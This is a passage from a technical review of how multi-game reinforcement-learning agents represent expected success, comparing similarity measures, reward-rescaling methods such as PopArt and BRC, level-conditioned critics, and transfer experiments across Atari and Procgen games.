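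If a method for reading expected success from an agent's internal signal also works in new games, and editing that signal changes the agent's behaviour there as predicted, that would be good evidence that the agent uses a shared format across games. It would not establish whether the signal amounts to a goal.

### Why similarity scores are a poor substitute

Researchers often compare representations with a single similarity score instead of a probe. The main methods start from the same idea, which is to look at how the features of different inputs relate to each other. Representational similarity analysis measures how similar the features are for every pair of inputs, and then compares the resulting pattern between networks or with a hypothesis. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposes for comparing neural networks, reduces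 the comparison to one number between 0 and 1. For two tables of features X and Y, with one row per input and with each column's average subtracted, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The paper that proposes it also calls measuring representational similarity "an ill-defined problem", because it is unclear which aspects of a representation ought to count.

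CKA needs matching rows, but no moment in a space battle corresponds to a particular moment in a maze. One could pair moments of equal value, but in the two-feature example this gives a badly misleading answer. The features are (v, 0) in game A and (0, v) in game B, and CKA is exactly 1, its maximum, although no probe from game A works in game B. This happens because CKA ignores rotations, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. Representational similarity analysis also ignores them when it compares two separate patterns. Ignoring rotations makes sense for separately trained networks, whose features come in no particular order, but for two games inside one network, we want to know whether value has the same direction in both.

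CKA can also be close to 0 when the value format is shared. Suppose both games store value in the first feature, while the second feature varies ten times as much for reasons unrelated to value that differ between the games. A value probe trained on one game works perfectly on the other, but CKA is about 0.0001. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the general result that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach 0 even for networks that compute the same function.

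Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much damage to a representation each similarity measure would miss. They deleted the directions of variation in the last layer of BERT, a language model, one by one, starting with the smallest. Their baseline was the difference between two copies of the model trained from different random starting points. The difference measured by CKA exceeded this baseline only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, a probe's accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

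Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, crossed the threshold sooner, at about 85%. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching directions that correlate strongly, crossed it at about 55%. But by that measure, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in the same copy. CKA's insensitivity to small directions is a serious weakness here because value may take up one small direction among hundreds.

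Studies of reinforcement learning have used both approaches. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) uses CKA to compare the layers of policy networks across navigation tasks. Halvagal and colleagues used representational similarity analysis in their maze study, and made it more informative by deciding in advance which pairs of locations should have similar representations. They also checked how much their groupings overlapped, and found that 62% of the pairs of locations in equivalent positions also shared a best action. The DQN agent would therefore show some similarity between same-action locations whatever it had learned. To test whether the type of learning caused the difference between DQN and PPO, they trained a third agent that learned values, as DQN does, but only from its current play, as PPO does. Its features followed the DQN pattern.

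This analysis could be adapted to work across games by subtracting each game's average features, then testing whether high-value moments in a maze are more similar to high-value moments in a space battle than to low-value ones. Because this compares features directly inside one network, rotating the features in one game would change the result. In the two-feature example, every cross-game pair would correctly have a similarity of 0.

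### What researchers have tried so far

No published study seems to have taken a multi-game actor-critic agent, trained a value probe on some of its games and tested the probe on others. Several studies have run parts of this test in other settings. For instance, Zhang, Nie and colleagues and *SAFE* (2025) tested success probes on robot tasks left out of the probes' training, with mixed results.

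The closest work in Atari is *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It freezes an agent's features after training on one version of a game, such as Freeway, then learns new values on top of them in another version instead of reusing the original readout. This worked where random features generally did not, so the features were useful in both versions. But relearning would also succeed in the two-feature example, where a fresh probe on game B finds the weights (0, 1).

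Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing both format and use. They trained probes to predict, from a language model's internal states, whether its answer to a question would be correct, and identified the neurons each probe relied on most. These neurons overlapped far more than expected by chance across two sets of mathematics problems and a third reasoning benchmark. This overlap is weaker than a shared value format, because two probes can rely on the same neurons but weight them differently. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two neurons but are perpendicular.

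They then switched off the top 1% of these neurons in one layer, chosen with a probe trained on mathematics. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.0% on one set of mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8% on the other, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the third benchmark. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points. Switching off a random 1% did not reduce accuracy on the first set.

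Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may simply be ones with unusually large activity. Their own comparison gives this concern some support, because switching off 1% of neurons in another layer, picked by a general-purpose pruning method without reference to value, lowered accuracy by 27 points. Switching off the neurons the probe picked in that layer lowered it by 61.6 points, so large activity alone may not explain the drop. But a drop in accuracy does not establish that the model was using those neurons as an estimate of success.

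## How do agents trained on many games put different scores on one scale?

The held-out-game test needs one agent that plays many games reasonably well, and differences in scoring between games make such an agent hard to train. A good game of Boxing earns a few dozen points, while a good game of Crazy Climber earns tens of thousands, and a network that learns both has to adjust the same weights for both scales. The methods researchers use to handle this also set the units of the critic's value estimate and often determine whether each game gets its own value head.

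### Why large scores crowd out small ones

In an actor-critic update, the actor and the critic both change in proportion to G − v(s), the gap between the return and the critic's estimate. This gap is measured in the game's own points. When Hessel and colleagues trained an agent without clipping its rewards, the running average of returns passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never rose above 15 in Bowling. If the critic is wrong by 10% of that average in each game, the gap is 250 in Crazy Climber and 1.5 in Bowling. One moment of Crazy Climber then changes the shared weights about 170 times as much as one moment of Bowling, although the critic's percentage error is the same in both.

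A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the updates from Crazy Climber and Bowling by the same factor. If the rate were low enough to keep training stable on Crazy Climber, the agent would learn almost nothing from Bowling.

Hessel and colleagues trace the imbalance to the size of the rewards, how often they come, and how skilled the agent is. Reward clipping addresses only their size, and it changes what the agent learns to pursue. In the earlier example, one agent scores every 10 steps and the other every 100, so their values differ by a factor of about sixteen even when every reward is 1. Skill also changes during training, so a scale that fits an agent's values early on will be wrong once it has improved.

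One option is to measure the size of each game's rewards in advance and rescale them by a fixed multiplier. *ARROW* (2026), which trains agents on tasks one after another, sets the multiplier for each Atari game using results from agents that learned that game alone. The multipliers range from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing, and performance on games with small rewards was worse without them. *ARROW* also tested an automatic, nonlinear rescaling of advantages, but it hurt performance on single games. The CoinRun variants needed no multipliers because they share one reward structure. Fixed multipliers are simple, but they require training a separate agent on every game first.

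*ARROW* names two standard alternatives. One is symlog, from the agent DreamerV3. Symlog replaces a positive number x with ln(x + 1) and treats negative numbers symmetrically. A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and 1,000 becomes 6.9, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to a tenfold one. The same formula applies to every game, so the agent needs no information about which game it is playing, but some of the difference in scale remains. The other alternative, PopArt, keeps separate statistics for each game.

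Training one agent on many Atari games is still not routine. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains a single agent on 26 of them and compares it with 26 separately trained copies of an earlier agent, UniZero. It uses this comparison because standard baselines for one agent learning the full Atari collection by playing were lacking, and because UniZero's multi-game version performed much worse. Researchers who want to run the held-out-game test therefore have few agents to choose from.

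### PopArt and one value head per game

PopArt, short for "preserving outputs precisely, while adaptively rescaling targets", began as a method for agents that learn values without a separate actor. In 2018, Hessel and colleagues extended it to actor-critic agents that learn many games at once. They built on IMPALA, a training system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel while one central learner updates the weights. Their agent, PopArt-IMPALA, has one torso, one policy head and a separate value head for each of 57 Atari games.

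The critic's estimate for game i is

v_i(s) = σ_i · n_i(s) + μ_i, where n_i(s) = w_i · f(s) + b_i

This is the linear value head from earlier, with separate weights w_i and a separate constant b_i for each game. Its output n_i is a normalised estimate. The numbers μ_i and σ_i are the running average and standard deviation of the returns in that game, which the learner updates as new returns G come in:

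μ ← (1 − β)μ + βG

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βG²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

With β = 0.0003, the influence of an old return halves after about 2,300 updates, so the statistics change gradually as the agent improves.

Training then uses a normalised gap, (G − μ_i)/σ_i − n_i(s), for both the actor and the critic. By the definition of v_i, this equals (G − v_i(s))/σ_i, so the average cancels out and the actor's update uses the ordinary advantage divided by the game's standard deviation. Beating the critic's estimate by 200 points in a game with a standard deviation of 400 therefore gives the same value, 0.5, as beating it by 1 point in a game with a standard deviation of 2.

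This creates a new problem. Whenever μ or σ changes, the critic's estimate would change too, even if the critic had learned nothing new. PopArt cancels this effect by adjusting the head at the same moment:

w' = (σ/σ')w

b' = (σb + μ − μ')/σ'

where the primes mark the new values. For example, say the average return rises from 1,000 to 1,100 and the standard deviation from 400 to 500. Then w' = 0.8w, and b' = (400b − 100)/500 = 0.8b − 0.2.

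In a state where w · f(s) is 0.5 and b is 0.25, the normalised estimate before the change is 0.75 and the value is 400 × 0.75 + 1,000 = 1,300. After the change, the weighted sum is 0.4, the constant is 0, and the value is still 500 × 0.4 + 1,100 = 1,300. Without the adjustment, the estimate would have jumped to 500 × 0.75 + 1,100 = 1,475, an error of 175 points caused only by the change in normalisation.

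During training, the learner uses the game's number to choose which value head to update. The actor doesn't receive it, so the shared torso has to identify the game from the screen. Hessel and colleagues point out that this is harder than the usual multi-task setup, in which the agent gets a task label even at test time.

"Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt" compares PopArt-IMPALA with ordinary IMPALA, which has one value head for all games and no rescaling. The scores below are medians over the 57 games, where 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human player. Test games began either from randomised starts or from positions human players had reached.

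| Training rewards | Test starts | IMPALA | PopArt-IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | Randomised | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Clipped | Human | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Unclipped | Randomised | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Unclipped | Human | 1.0% | 93.7% |

Without reward clipping, ordinary IMPALA learned nothing in at least half of the games, whereas PopArt-IMPALA lost only a few points. The PopArt agent trained on the same total number of frames as 57 separate DQN agents (200 million per game) and outperformed them. Its median score was 110%, but many games remained well below that level, so a probing study would need to check which games the agent plays well.

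PopArt-IMPALA adds both rescaling and a separate head for each game to ordinary IMPALA. To isolate the effect of rescaling, Hessel and colleagues trained a control agent with separate heads but no rescaling. It did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, with and without clipping, so the gain came from the rescaling. Separate heads may not have helped because Atari games look so different that the torso can easily tell them apart, which lets even a single head give a suitable estimate for each game.

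Rescaling also helped on a set of 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D first-person environment. On the training levels, the average score rose from 60.6% to 73.5% of a human's, with each task's score capped at 100%.

### BRC and a learned vector for each task

In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) replaced the separate heads with one large critic that receives a task embedding. They tested their method, BRC, on 283 tasks, most of which involve simulated robots. For the robot tasks, BRC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), in which the critic estimates the value of taking an action in a given state and the actor earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The agent is decoupled, meaning the actor and critic are separate networks, but both receive the same task embeddings.

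BRC first puts the rewards on a common scale. For each task, it keeps track of Ḡ, the largest return seen so far from any state, ignoring the sign. It then rescales every reward r to

r' = 10r / (Ḡ + λ)

where λ allows for the actor's variety bonus. Leaving λ aside, if the largest return so far is 2,000, a reward of 100 becomes 0.5 and a state worth 1,000 points gets a value of 5. If the agent later achieves a return of 4,000, the same state should get 2.5. PopArt would adjust its value head at that moment. BRC applies the new scale whenever it draws stored experience for training, and the critic's estimates then catch up through ordinary learning.

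The critic is categorical, so it predicts a probability for each of 101 values between −10 and 10, spaced 0.2 apart. Its estimate is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities. If it gives 70% to a value of 4 and 30% to a value of 0, the estimate is 2.8. Training compares these probabilities with target probabilities using cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which depends less on the size of the values than squared error does. On nine tasks in which a simulated humanoid moves around, Nauman and colleagues found that reward scaling only partly evened out the training signals across tasks, and that cross-entropy balanced them much better.

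BRC learns an embedding of 32 numbers for each task from the critic's training signal. For robots, the agent appends the embedding to the sensor readings at the input of both the actor and the critic. In Atari, the embedding enters after the image torso, so the torso receives only the screen, while the later layers also receive the game's embedding.

Nauman and colleagues prefer embeddings to separate linear heads because such heads require the value in every task to be a weighted sum of the same features. An embedding lets the network compute different features for different tasks. On the nine humanoid tasks, embeddings beat separate heads at every network size the researchers tried. Separate heads beat single-task agents only when the network was large enough.

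Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of the larger critic, the cross-entropy loss and the embeddings, and credited about 60% of the improvement to the larger critic. Larger networks also had fewer gradient conflicts, where two tasks push the weights in opposing directions. Interference between tasks may therefore be partly due to small networks.

#### What the embeddings learned

Nauman and colleagues trained a critic on 80 tasks with 12 robot bodies, then plotted the task embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. Tasks with similar bodies landed close together, so the critic had learned some of the structure the tasks share without anyone labelling it.

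This clustering is weak evidence about the format of value. A task embedding stays the same throughout a task, so it can't record whether the current attempt is going well. The body also determines what the sensor readings mean, so the critic probably needs to sort tasks by body before it can estimate anything. Clustering by how the agent earns reward, with reaching a target in one group and staying upright in another, would be more direct evidence about expected success.

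#### Did one network play all 26 Atari games?

The appendix lists the 26 games as one multi-task training set. The table of scores has one column for agents trained on single games and another for the agent trained on all of them. The average score was 0.667 of a human's for the single-game agents and 0.849 for the shared agent.

The average makes the shared agent look stronger than it is. The shared agent scored higher than the single-game agents in 11 games and lower in 15. Boxing alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of the difference in the averages, because the shared agent scored 45.1 there and the single-game agent scored −0.1, against 12.1 for a human. In Bank Heist, the shared agent scored 104.5 and the single-game agent 959.7. The table may also contain an error, since the single-game scores for Ms. Pac-Man and Kung-Fu Master are both 6,310.5.

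The Atari version also has no separate actor, because it builds on DrQ-ε, a form of Q-learning. It chooses actions directly from its estimates of expected success, so we can't use it to learn whether an actor would use a critic's format.

#### How well BRC transfers

In one of three transfer tests, Nauman and colleagues started a new task with the weights of a multi-task agent. On 15 held-out robot tasks, this agent learned faster than a fresh one, even when the fresh agent received the stored experience from the earlier training. They also list 20 Atari games outside the original 26 as transfer tasks.

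Second, agents trained on six earlier humanoid tasks did better on three new ones than agents trained on three earlier tasks. Larger networks also transferred better.

The third test is the most striking because the network stayed frozen. After a simulated robot hand had learned to manipulate 85 objects, Nauman and colleagues gave it 29 new ones. For each new object, they used 300 steps of experience to choose the best embedding from those learned for the original 85. The hand then succeeded more than 90% of the time.

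The choice of embedding may not have mattered much, though, because most of the new objects could be handled with most of the old embeddings. The hand and the goal also stayed the same, and only the object's shape changed. This is closer to playing new levels of one game than to playing a new game.

In the first two tests, training continued on the new task, so the critic could have learned a new way of reading value. The third test involved no relearning, but the researchers measured the actor's success rather than the critic's accuracy. We can't tell from these results whether a value probe would carry over.

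According to the paper's limitations section, tasks that share a body usually helped each other, while mixing different bodies helped only in some cases. When there was no benefit, BRC still learned, though slightly more slowly. Atari games differ in rules, controls and graphics, so they probably resemble the mixed-body case.

### One critic across the levels of a single game

Rescaling puts scores from different games on similar scales, but a shared critic can mislead the actor even when the scales are similar. Liu and colleagues study this problem within single games whose levels share the same rules but differ in difficulty.

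Write V_z(s) for the value of a state in level z, and V̄(s) for the average value across the levels where the critic sees the same state. Liu and colleagues call the difference value mismatch:

e_z(s) = V_z(s) − V̄(s)

When a critic can't distinguish the levels, the actor receives the correct advantage plus e_z(s). This is why, in the earlier example, actions looked too good in the easy level and too bad in the hard one.

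One of their examples is a pair of one-step games with three actions. The actions earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the easy game and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the first action is best in both. The agent faces each game half the time and doesn't know which one it is playing. If it picks all three actions equally often, the value is 0.8 in the easy game and 0.2 in the hard one, and a critic shared between the games learns the average, 0.5.

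| Game | Action | Reward | Advantage with the shared value | Advantage with the game's own value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Best | 1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Easy | Middle | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Easy | Worst | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hard | Best | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hard | Middle | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Hard | Worst | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

With the shared value, the update makes the worst action in the easy game more likely and the best action in the hard game less likely. With separate values, the advantages are identical in both games and always have the right sign. At the paper's step size of 0.5, trying the worst action in the easy game once raises its probability from 33.3% to about 34.5% with the shared value, but lowers it to about 31.1% with the game's separate value.

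The harm comes from individual updates, since the two methods give the same advantages on average. With a shared value, the best action's advantages average (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2 and the worst action's average −0.2, the same as with separate values.

The mismatch persists as the agent improves. Once the agent almost always picks the best action, the shared value approaches 0.7, so the best action still gets an advantage of about −0.3 in the hard game. Liu and colleagues prove that the agent still converges on the best action. Unlike with separate values, though, backward steps never stop and only become smaller. In the long run, their frequency equals the share of games in which the best reward is below average, which is half in this example.

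#### What happened in Procgen

To remove the mismatch, Liu and colleagues gave the critic the level's number during training and left the actor unchanged. Besides the separate value heads described earlier, they tried a design called FiLM, which keeps a single head but stretches and shifts the critic's features by amounts that depend on a learned vector of 16 numbers for each level. A FiLM critic computes

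V(s, z) = w · (f(s) + γ_z ⊙ f(s) + β_z) + b

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the network computes γ_z and β_z from the level's vector. Multiplying this out shows that each level effectively has its own weights, w ⊙ (1 + γ_z), and its own constant. The difference from separate heads is that all of these weights come from 16 numbers per level, so the levels have to share more.

On new levels, separate heads raised the combined score by 40.8% over an ordinary shared critic, while FiLM raised it by 21.2%. The gain varied a lot between games. With separate heads, the average score rose from 1.08 to 2.65 in Caveflyer and from 5.76 to 6.80 in CoinRun, where the agent reached the coin in roughly 68% of new levels instead of 58%. Scores fell slightly in Heist and Plunder.

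Several controls suggest that the level information causes the improvement. In the pole-balancing task, separate heads brought no clear benefit when both levels had the same gravity. When the levels differed but every sample went to the same head, the agent performed about as badly as one with a shared critic. In the walking-robot task, a shared critic about five times as large still levelled off at the same low score, so extra parameters don't explain the other critics' advantage.

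Giving the level number to the actor as well made the walking robot perform much worse on both training and new terrain. Memorising the training levels would explain a drop on new terrain but not on the training terrain, so the cause is unclear. BRC's actor receives a task embedding and learns well, but BRC's tasks often require different behaviour, whereas the walking robot has the same job on every terrain.

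#### Why separate heads helped in one case and not the other

Hessel and colleagues found that separate heads helped only with rescaling. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, separate heads helped without it, and adding PopArt, a rescaling method, reduced the gain from 40.8% to 33.3% on new levels and from 24.2% to 10.0% on training levels.

These results are compatible if the two experiments involved different problems. Returns differ enormously in size across 57 Atari games, but the screen shows which game the agent is playing. Rewards are on a similar scale across levels of one Procgen game, but states that look alike can lead to very different outcomes. Rescaling addresses the first problem, and giving the critic the level's number addresses the second.

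The comparison between embeddings and separate heads is also unsettled. Embeddings did better on Nauman and colleagues' humanoid tasks, while separate heads did better than FiLM on Procgen and on the walking robot, where the final scores on new terrain were 190.4 for separate heads, 155.6 for FiLM and 90.7 for the shared critic. Neither result can be generalized, because the methods differ in more than how they encode the task. BRC's embedding passes through the whole critic, while FiLM only adjusts the critic's last features.

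### What each design fixes and what it leaves to training

| Design | Units of the critic's estimate | Final readout of value | What training determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA with one value head | Points, clipped or raw | The same weights for every game | How the earlier layers represent value |
| PopArt-IMPALA | Standard deviations from the agent's average return in that game, before conversion back to points | Separate weights for each game | Whether the 57 sets of weights use a common direction |
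| BRC | Fraction of the best return so far, times 10 | The same output layer for every task, through a set of probabilities | Whether the layers before the output use a common direction |
| Separate heads for levels | The common reward scale of one game | Separate weights for each level | How far the levels' weights move apart |
| FiLM for levels | The common reward scale of one game | One set of weights, stretched differently for each level | How much stretching each level needs |

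None of these scales measures the probability of success. PopArt's normalised estimate depends on the agent's own past returns, so equally good situations can have very different estimates. Suppose two games each pay 1 for winning and 0 for losing, with a discount close to 1 and no bootstrapping. If the agent wins 90% of the time in the first game, its returns have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A state from which it is certain to win then has a normalised estimate of (1 − 0.9)/0.3, or about 0.33. If it wins only 10% of the time in the second game, a state from which it is certain to win has an estimate of (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3.

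BRC's scale would give a guaranteed win about 10 in both games, ignoring the variety bonus, because the best return in each is 1. It has a different weakness in games with open-ended scores. The largest return seen so far never goes down, so one lucky run can make every later state in that game look mediocre.

A single probe trained on a PopArt agent's normalised estimates would therefore predict how a state compares with the agent's usual results. This could be a reasonable target, but it differs from expected success. Testing with rank correlations within each game avoids the issue.

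PopArt's rescaling does not change the direction of the value weights either. In the worked example, w' = 0.8w is shorter than w but points the same way. If the weights for two games end up pointing in similar directions, the similarity must come from the ordinary training updates or the initial weights. The design does not require the directions to match, because each head only has to work for its own game, as in the two-feature example.

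BRC imposes a common readout at the output, but its critic is categorical. The output layer computes 101 scores as weighted sums of the last features, converts them to probabilities, and uses those to average the possible values. The conversion to probabilities is nonlinear, so a linear probe on the features may only approximate the critic's estimate. A researcher can still compute the estimate exactly by running the whole output layer.

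The common readout also doesn't imply a shared value format deeper in the network, because a task embedding can act as a switch between formats. Say the torso produces (v, u) in game A and (u, v) in game B, where v is the value, u is something unrelated, and both lie between 0 and 1. No single weighted sum reads v in both games. Now let the embedding be one number e, equal to 0 in game A and 1 in game B, and let the next layer compute

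max(0, x₁ − e) + max(0, x₂ − (1 − e))

where x₁ and x₂ are the torso's two features. In game A, this gives max(0, v) + max(0, u − 1) = v. In game B, it gives max(0, u − 1) + max(0, v) = v. A probe trained on game A would therefore work in game B after this layer and fail before it.

The choice of layer therefore matters in any test on a BRC-style agent. In the Atari version, the natural comparison is between the image torso, which does not receive the embedding, and the layers after it. If a probe transfers only in the later layers, the agent has a shared value format there, but that format depends on a label the designers supplied for each game.

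The level-conditioned critics allow an easier check within one game. Liu and colleagues started all 200 value heads as exact copies, so any difference between them at the end comes from training. If the heads were still nearly parallel after training, the levels would mostly share one direction for value, with different shifts and stretches. A shift alone wasn't enough in the pole-balancing experiment, but a stretch could account for the rest without any change of direction.

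PopArt-IMPALA would be the most informative of these agents to probe for a format shared across games. It plays 57 games with one torso, its actor receives no game label, and its separate value heads allow the torso to represent value along a different direction in each game. If a probe trained on 40 of those games could rank the states of the other 17 by expected success, the designers' choice of readout could not explain the result.

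## Do value features learned on some games help on others?

Until someone runs the held-out-game test, the closest evidence comes from transfer experiments. Researchers train a network on some games, keep part of it, and check whether a new agent learns another game faster or better with that part. Most of these networks are Q-learning agents, which have no separate actor, so the results mainly concern how a critic represents value. The main studies date from 2024 or earlier and used networks that are small by current standards. BRC's 2025 transfer tests do not settle the question either.

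### Why transfer is indirect evidence

The early layers of a network detect shapes and movement, the late layers combine these into features, and the value reader at the end uses those features to estimate value. A researcher can transfer any of these parts to a new game, but most studies replace the value reader. Good performance on the new game then shows only that the transferred layers supply useful information.

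For example, suppose one feature measures how close the nearest moving object is to the player. A high reading would mean higher expected success in a ball game, because the player is about to return the ball, but lower expected success in a game about dodging bombs. An agent that starts the bomb game with this feature has much less to learn than one that starts from raw pixels, so transfer would appear to work very well. But the value reader from the ball game would rank the bomb game's states backwards.

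### Layers moved between single-game agents

Tyo and Lipton, in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, tested transfer on the Atari games Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with a five-layer network. After training an agent on one game, they copied its first two or first four layers into a new agent, gave the remaining layers, including the output layer, random weights, and trained the new agent on the same game or a different one. They either froze the copied layers or let them keep learning.

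With four frozen layers, the new agent could learn only a linear readout of the old features. On Krull, freezing four layers from Krull's own agent gave faster learning and a higher final score than training from scratch. Freezing only two layers from Berzerk's agent also beat training from scratch on Krull, but layers from Krull did not help on Berzerk. The benefit on Krull fits the idea that early visual features transfer between similar games better than late features do, but the evidence is one pair of games with three runs per setting.

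On River Raid, a new agent built on four frozen layers from an agent trained on the same game never learned to play well, even though the original agent had played well with a linear readout of exactly those features. The new agent therefore failed to learn how to use information that the features contained. A failed transfer from a different game could have the same cause, so it isn't good evidence that agents represent value differently in the two games.

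*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares early and late layers more directly. It trains one agent on ten Atari games, then continues training it on a new game (fine-tuning). One version keeps all the layers, and the other keeps only the convolutional layers, which process the image, and relearns the rest. Both performed about as well as each other and as training from scratch. The paper suggests that Atari games may share little transferable knowledge. If the late layers held a reusable signal of expected success, keeping them should have helped. But keeping the early layers didn't help much either, so the experiment may have been a poor setting for any kind of transfer.

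### Features learned without rewards

In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional layers without rewards. Given one frame, the network had to pick from hundreds of candidates the one that came shortly afterwards in the same recording. This teaches the network to track things that persist and move, but not which situations are good. They then froze these layers and trained a separate PPO agent on them for each game.

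Layers trained on eight Atari games together gave lower scores on three of the games than layers trained on each of those games alone. Doubling the number of filters per layer recovered part of the loss. When the layers were trained on seven games and tested on the eighth, scores on most games were lower than with layers trained on the test game, but still much higher than with frozen random layers. Transfer was stronger on simulated robots, where layers trained on four tasks matched or beat ordinary training on four others.

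Only early visual features could have transferred here, because the kept layers never received a reward signal and each PPO agent learned its own critic. The seven-game result is therefore a useful baseline for other studies. Some benefit on a new game is normal even when the kept layers have learned nothing about value, so reward-trained layers need to produce a larger benefit than this before it can be attributed to value features.

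Knowledge of the controls can also transfer between games. *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022) trains on four Atari games and tests on a fifth, for which few recordings include the player's actions. Scores were up to about 500% higher than with training on the fifth game alone. Most of the gain came from a model that infers which action the player took between frames, which doesn't require estimating expected success. Pretraining only the model that chooses actions did not produce the same gain.

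### One Q-network for 40 games

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) reports the largest of these experiments, which trains a single Q-network on 40 Atari games. The network learns offline, from recorded play by DQN agents at various stages of learning, and never plays during training. All games share the network's image layers and later layers, but each has its own linear output.

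Trained on 400 million recorded steps of mediocre play, which averaged 51% of human level, the network reached 77.8%. These averages cover only the middle half of the games, to limit the effect of extreme scores. A Decision Transformer, a model that learns to choose actions that lead to a requested return, reached 30.6% on the same data. On better recordings, the network reached 114.1% and the Decision Transformer 111.8%.

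Like BRC, the network predicts probabilities over a range of possible returns. With the largest network in this comparison, its median score was 98.9%, against 59.5% for squared error, although the squared-error version also standardised the reward scales. In preliminary tests, adaptive rescaling methods such as PopArt did not eliminate this difference.

To test transfer, the researchers kept the pretrained image layers, reset all later layers to random weights, and trained the network on 1% of the recordings for each of five new games: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, StarGunner and Pong. The pretrained network scored 45% higher than the same network trained from scratch. It also beat networks whose image layers had been pretrained without rewards.

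This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier studies gave, but not of a shared value format. The researchers discarded the later layers and the 40 value readers, where a common direction for value would be easiest to find. The comparison with reward-free learning is also uneven, because one of the reward-free networks differed in architecture as well as training. It was a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images, and it used a vision transformer with frozen weights.

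The researchers also tried learning by playing. After 3 million frames of practice on new variants of Breakout, Freeway and H.E.R.O., the pretrained network beat both the same network trained from scratch and a single-game DQN agent trained on 50 million frames. None of the pretrained networks did well on Space Invaders, a new game. The paper suggests that the networks explored poorly, which is plausible because offline learning uses recorded play and doesn't require them to explore. This failure is therefore weak evidence about value as well.

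### Do reward-trained features transfer better than reward-free ones?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made a fairer comparison by giving every method the same data and the same network. They pretrained image layers on 10 million recorded steps from 50 Atari games with four kinds of method, which learned from:

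- single images, such as by filling in hidden parts;
- video, by relating frames that are close in time;
- video plus the player's actions, such as by imitating the player;
- video, actions and rewards, using offline Q-learning or a Decision Transformer.

They then froze the image layers, retrained all the later layers, and tested each network on the 50 familiar games, ten new games of familiar types such as shooters and mazes, and five new games with very different rules. In one test, the later layers learned to imitate expert play from 50,000 frames, and in the other they learned by playing for 50,000 steps.

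The methods that used rewards did best on the familiar games. On both groups of new games, they did worse than the methods that learned from video alone or from video and actions. Learning from video alone worked best on the five most different games.

This is the most relevant pretraining study because it separates what reward adds from what vision adds. The advantage of reward training mostly disappeared on new games, which suggests that whatever the image layers learned from rewards was largely specific to the training games. If they had learned a general signal of expected success, reward training should have helped on new games too. The researchers give the example of a network that learns that shooting enemies is good and is then used on a game that also penalises missed shots.

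But these results call for caution because the later layers, which the study replaced, could still have contained a shared value format. The imitation test also does not require a value estimate, and the reward group includes the Decision Transformer, which does not estimate value.

The study also visualised which parts of the screen the networks responded to most. In Space Invaders, networks trained with actions or rewards responded most to the player's cannon, whereas a network trained on video did not. The same pattern appeared in Assault, a shooter that none of the networks were trained on. So the networks may have carried over an ability to find the player, which is useful in almost any game and doesn't depend on whether the player is winning.

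Kim and colleagues' results may differ from those of the 40-game Q-network, whose features beat reward-free ones on new games, because of the choice of reward-free methods. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on hiding parts of images did poorly in games with tiny objects, and the ball in Pong is only a few pixels wide. The 40-game network also had at least 40 times as much data. But when Kim and colleagues increased their own data tenfold, the effect on new games was mixed, and learning from video still worked best on the games least like the training games.

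### Many artificial rewards in one game

Features can also make value easy to read without containing any particular signal of success. In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) trained image layers to predict value for up to 100 artificial rewards in each game, where value meant the return that an agent pressing buttons at random would get. To create each reward, they passed the screen through a random, untrained network and gave a reward of 1 whenever the output exceeded a threshold, set so that a chosen share of states received it.

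This works because value under a fixed policy is a weighted sum of expected visits:

v(s) = Σ m(s, x) · r(x)

where the sum runs over all states x, r(x) is the reward in x, and m(s, x) is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit x when it starts from s. If the features capture these visits, a linear reader can find the value for any reward.

Suppose three features record the expected visits to a coin, a key and a pit. If the game gives a reward of 1 for the coin, the value reader has weights (1, 0, 0). If the rewards are instead 1 for the key and −1 for the pit, the weights are (0, 1, −1). Both readers compute value exactly from the same features, but their directions are perpendicular. Features can therefore be ideal for learning new values without having a common direction for value.

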